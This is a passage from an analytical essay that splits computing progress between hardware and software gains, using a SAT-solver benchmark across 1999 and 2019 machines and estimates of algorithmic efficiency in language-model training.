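Hippke did not finish testing old and new programs on both old and new machines, but researchers have done so for satisfiability (SAT), a problem outside games. A SAT solver is given a logical formula and must find true-or-false values for its variables that make the whole formula true, or show that none exist. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran three older solvers and three newer ones on a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999 and on a 2.6 GHz Xeon from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems, and the table shows how many it solved.

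| Solver | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

Fichte and colleagues compared new solvers on the old machine with old solvers on the new one. The new solvers did slightly better, so the researchers concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

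The other half of the table is more informative about adaptation. The best old solver on the old machine solves 73 problems, and the best new solver on the new machine solves 195. Upgrading the machine first adds 20 problems and the new solver then adds 102, which gives hardware 16% of the gain. Upgrading the solver first adds 33 and the new machine then adds 89, which gives hardware 73%. Averaging the two orders gives hardware 45%, close to the even split that several people have proposed for chess. But the average hides the interaction between the two: the new machine adds 69 more problems with the new solver than with the old one, a difference of more than half the total gain.

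The size of that interaction depends on the test set, because a different mix of easy and hard problems would change every count. The order of the solvers is better evidence of the interaction. Glucose beat CaDiCaL and CaDiCaL beat MapleSat19 on the old machine, but the order was reversed on the new one. Rescaling the scores could not produce that reversal, so some recent solvers depend on modern machines. The new machine was faster but also had more memory, 128 gigabytes against 1.5, so speed may not be the only cause.

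The choice of years also affects the shares here. SAT solvers improved greatly in the late 1990s, when programmers designed them to record the cause of each dead end and avoid repeating it. All three older solvers already did this. A comparison that began in the early 1990s would have included that advance and might have given software a larger share.

### Software gains in language models

As with chess, researchers now ask how much compute better software has saved in training language models, and whether the saving depends on scale. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, or 2.83 a year. Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify which inventions accounted for that factor.

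They trained small transformers, undid one modern improvement at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same prediction error. Most changes saved less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlapped. The separate savings multiply to a factor of 21.7 over the older LSTM design, but the combined improvements saved only a factor of 7.9. Even after adding estimates from other papers for changes they didn't test, they could account for less than a factor of 100 at small scales.

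They argue that the rest appears only at large scales, because the transformer's error fell faster than the LSTM's as training compute grew. They extrapolate that at 2023 training budgets, switching from LSTMs to early transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a better way of dividing compute between larger models and more data, adds a factor of 3.7. The whole gain they could reconstruct is a factor of 3,360, or 2.1 a year over eleven years, and the two changes together make up 88% of it, measured in logarithms. The earlier factor of 22,000 comes to about 2.5 a year over the same period, so the yearly rates are closer than the totals.

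The extrapolation is long, because the networks had at most 29 million parameters and the fitted curves start at 10^16 operations, while a 2023 compute budget was about 10^22. A better-tuned LSTM could narrow the gap, although the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain when the researchers varied the difference in the curves' exponents by 25%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats the bias of past progress towards large scales as conclusively shown. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments are good evidence for this bias, but they leave its size uncertain.

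If the bias is real, the measured rate of software progress depends on which old method is used for comparison. For example, if modern transformers with mixture-of-experts, a design that runs only part of the network at a time, are trained with more compute each year, their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year. Their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two, so the growth rate is zero. Since nothing new is invented during this period, all of the apparent software progress comes from the added compute.

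*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines 1,324 scores from 179 models into a single capability scale. It then treats capability as a constant times the logarithm of training compute, plus a term for better algorithms. This is the log model from chess with a different measure of performance. The paper estimates the effect of compute from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, which corresponds to holding a chess program fixed.

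The central estimate is a sixfold gain in efficiency every year, with a range from 1 to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from the slope of capability against compute. The LLaMA 2 family implies a fourfold yearly gain and the LLaMA 3.1 family a twentyfold one. The newer family's figure is higher because its capability rose less with compute and, in the model, the difference counts as algorithmic progress. The researchers were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. They also assumed that gains don't depend on scale, because they lacked the data to test this.

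Gundlach and colleagues cite a 4.1-fold annual growth in the training compute of notable models. Combining that rate with each estimate gives a rough split of progress between compute and software, counted in doublings of compute or its software equivalent.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 66% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.83-fold | 58% |
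| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, central estimate | 6-fold | 44% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, full range | 1- to 50-fold | 100% to 27% |

The shares of progress due to hardware and software can change even if every doubling of compute stays equally valuable. With efficiency growing 2.83-fold a year, slowing compute growth from 4.1-fold to twofold a year would cut compute's share from 58% to 40%. If software gains depend on scale, they would slow too, so compute's share would fall less and total progress would slow more. A forecaster who expects compute growth to slow therefore needs to know whether software gains depend on scale, which can't be determined with much confidence from the present data.

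The overall pace of progress can change too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that frontier capability rose about twice as fast after April 2024 as before. A linear forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably because developers then adopted reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The paper's method for detecting such changes wrongly found one in 38% of simulated histories that had none, so the date of the change is less certain than the growth that followed it.

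### Training compute and compute per move

Some lessons from chess apply to AI because they don't depend on the game. Capability on the Rosetta scale has risen in a nearly straight line over the longer run, but very different mixtures of hardware and software could have produced that line, as with the Swedish rating series. In Christiano's two chess matches, the size of the software gain depended on the level of play. Gundlach and colleagues' choice of reference model raises the same difficulty.

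The shape of Houdini's curve does not carry over to language-model training, because the chess tests vary the compute a finished program uses per move, while the language-model studies vary the compute used for training. In Connect Four and Pentago, returns to training stayed steady until play was perfect, so a bend in a chess program's curve is weak evidence for a bend in the returns to training.

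Draws cause part of the bend in Houdini's rating curve, and most of the tasks people want from AI don't have draws. Many of those tasks also have no upper limit like perfect play, although a single benchmark has one, since no model can score above 100%.

Compute has also grown for different reasons in chess and AI. The home computers in Hippke's series sped up almost entirely because of better chips. Training compute for notable AI models has doubled about every six months, which requires developers to spend more as well as buy better chips. Spending can stop growing long before chips stop improving, and if it does, the share of progress due to compute would change quickly.

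Reasoning models are the closest counterpart to a chess engine given more time. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to these models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute, though each answer costs substantially more. Measuring their compute term as Laskos measured Houdini's would require repeatedly doubling one trained model's thinking time and recording how much each doubling adds on tasks where scores are still far from the maximum.
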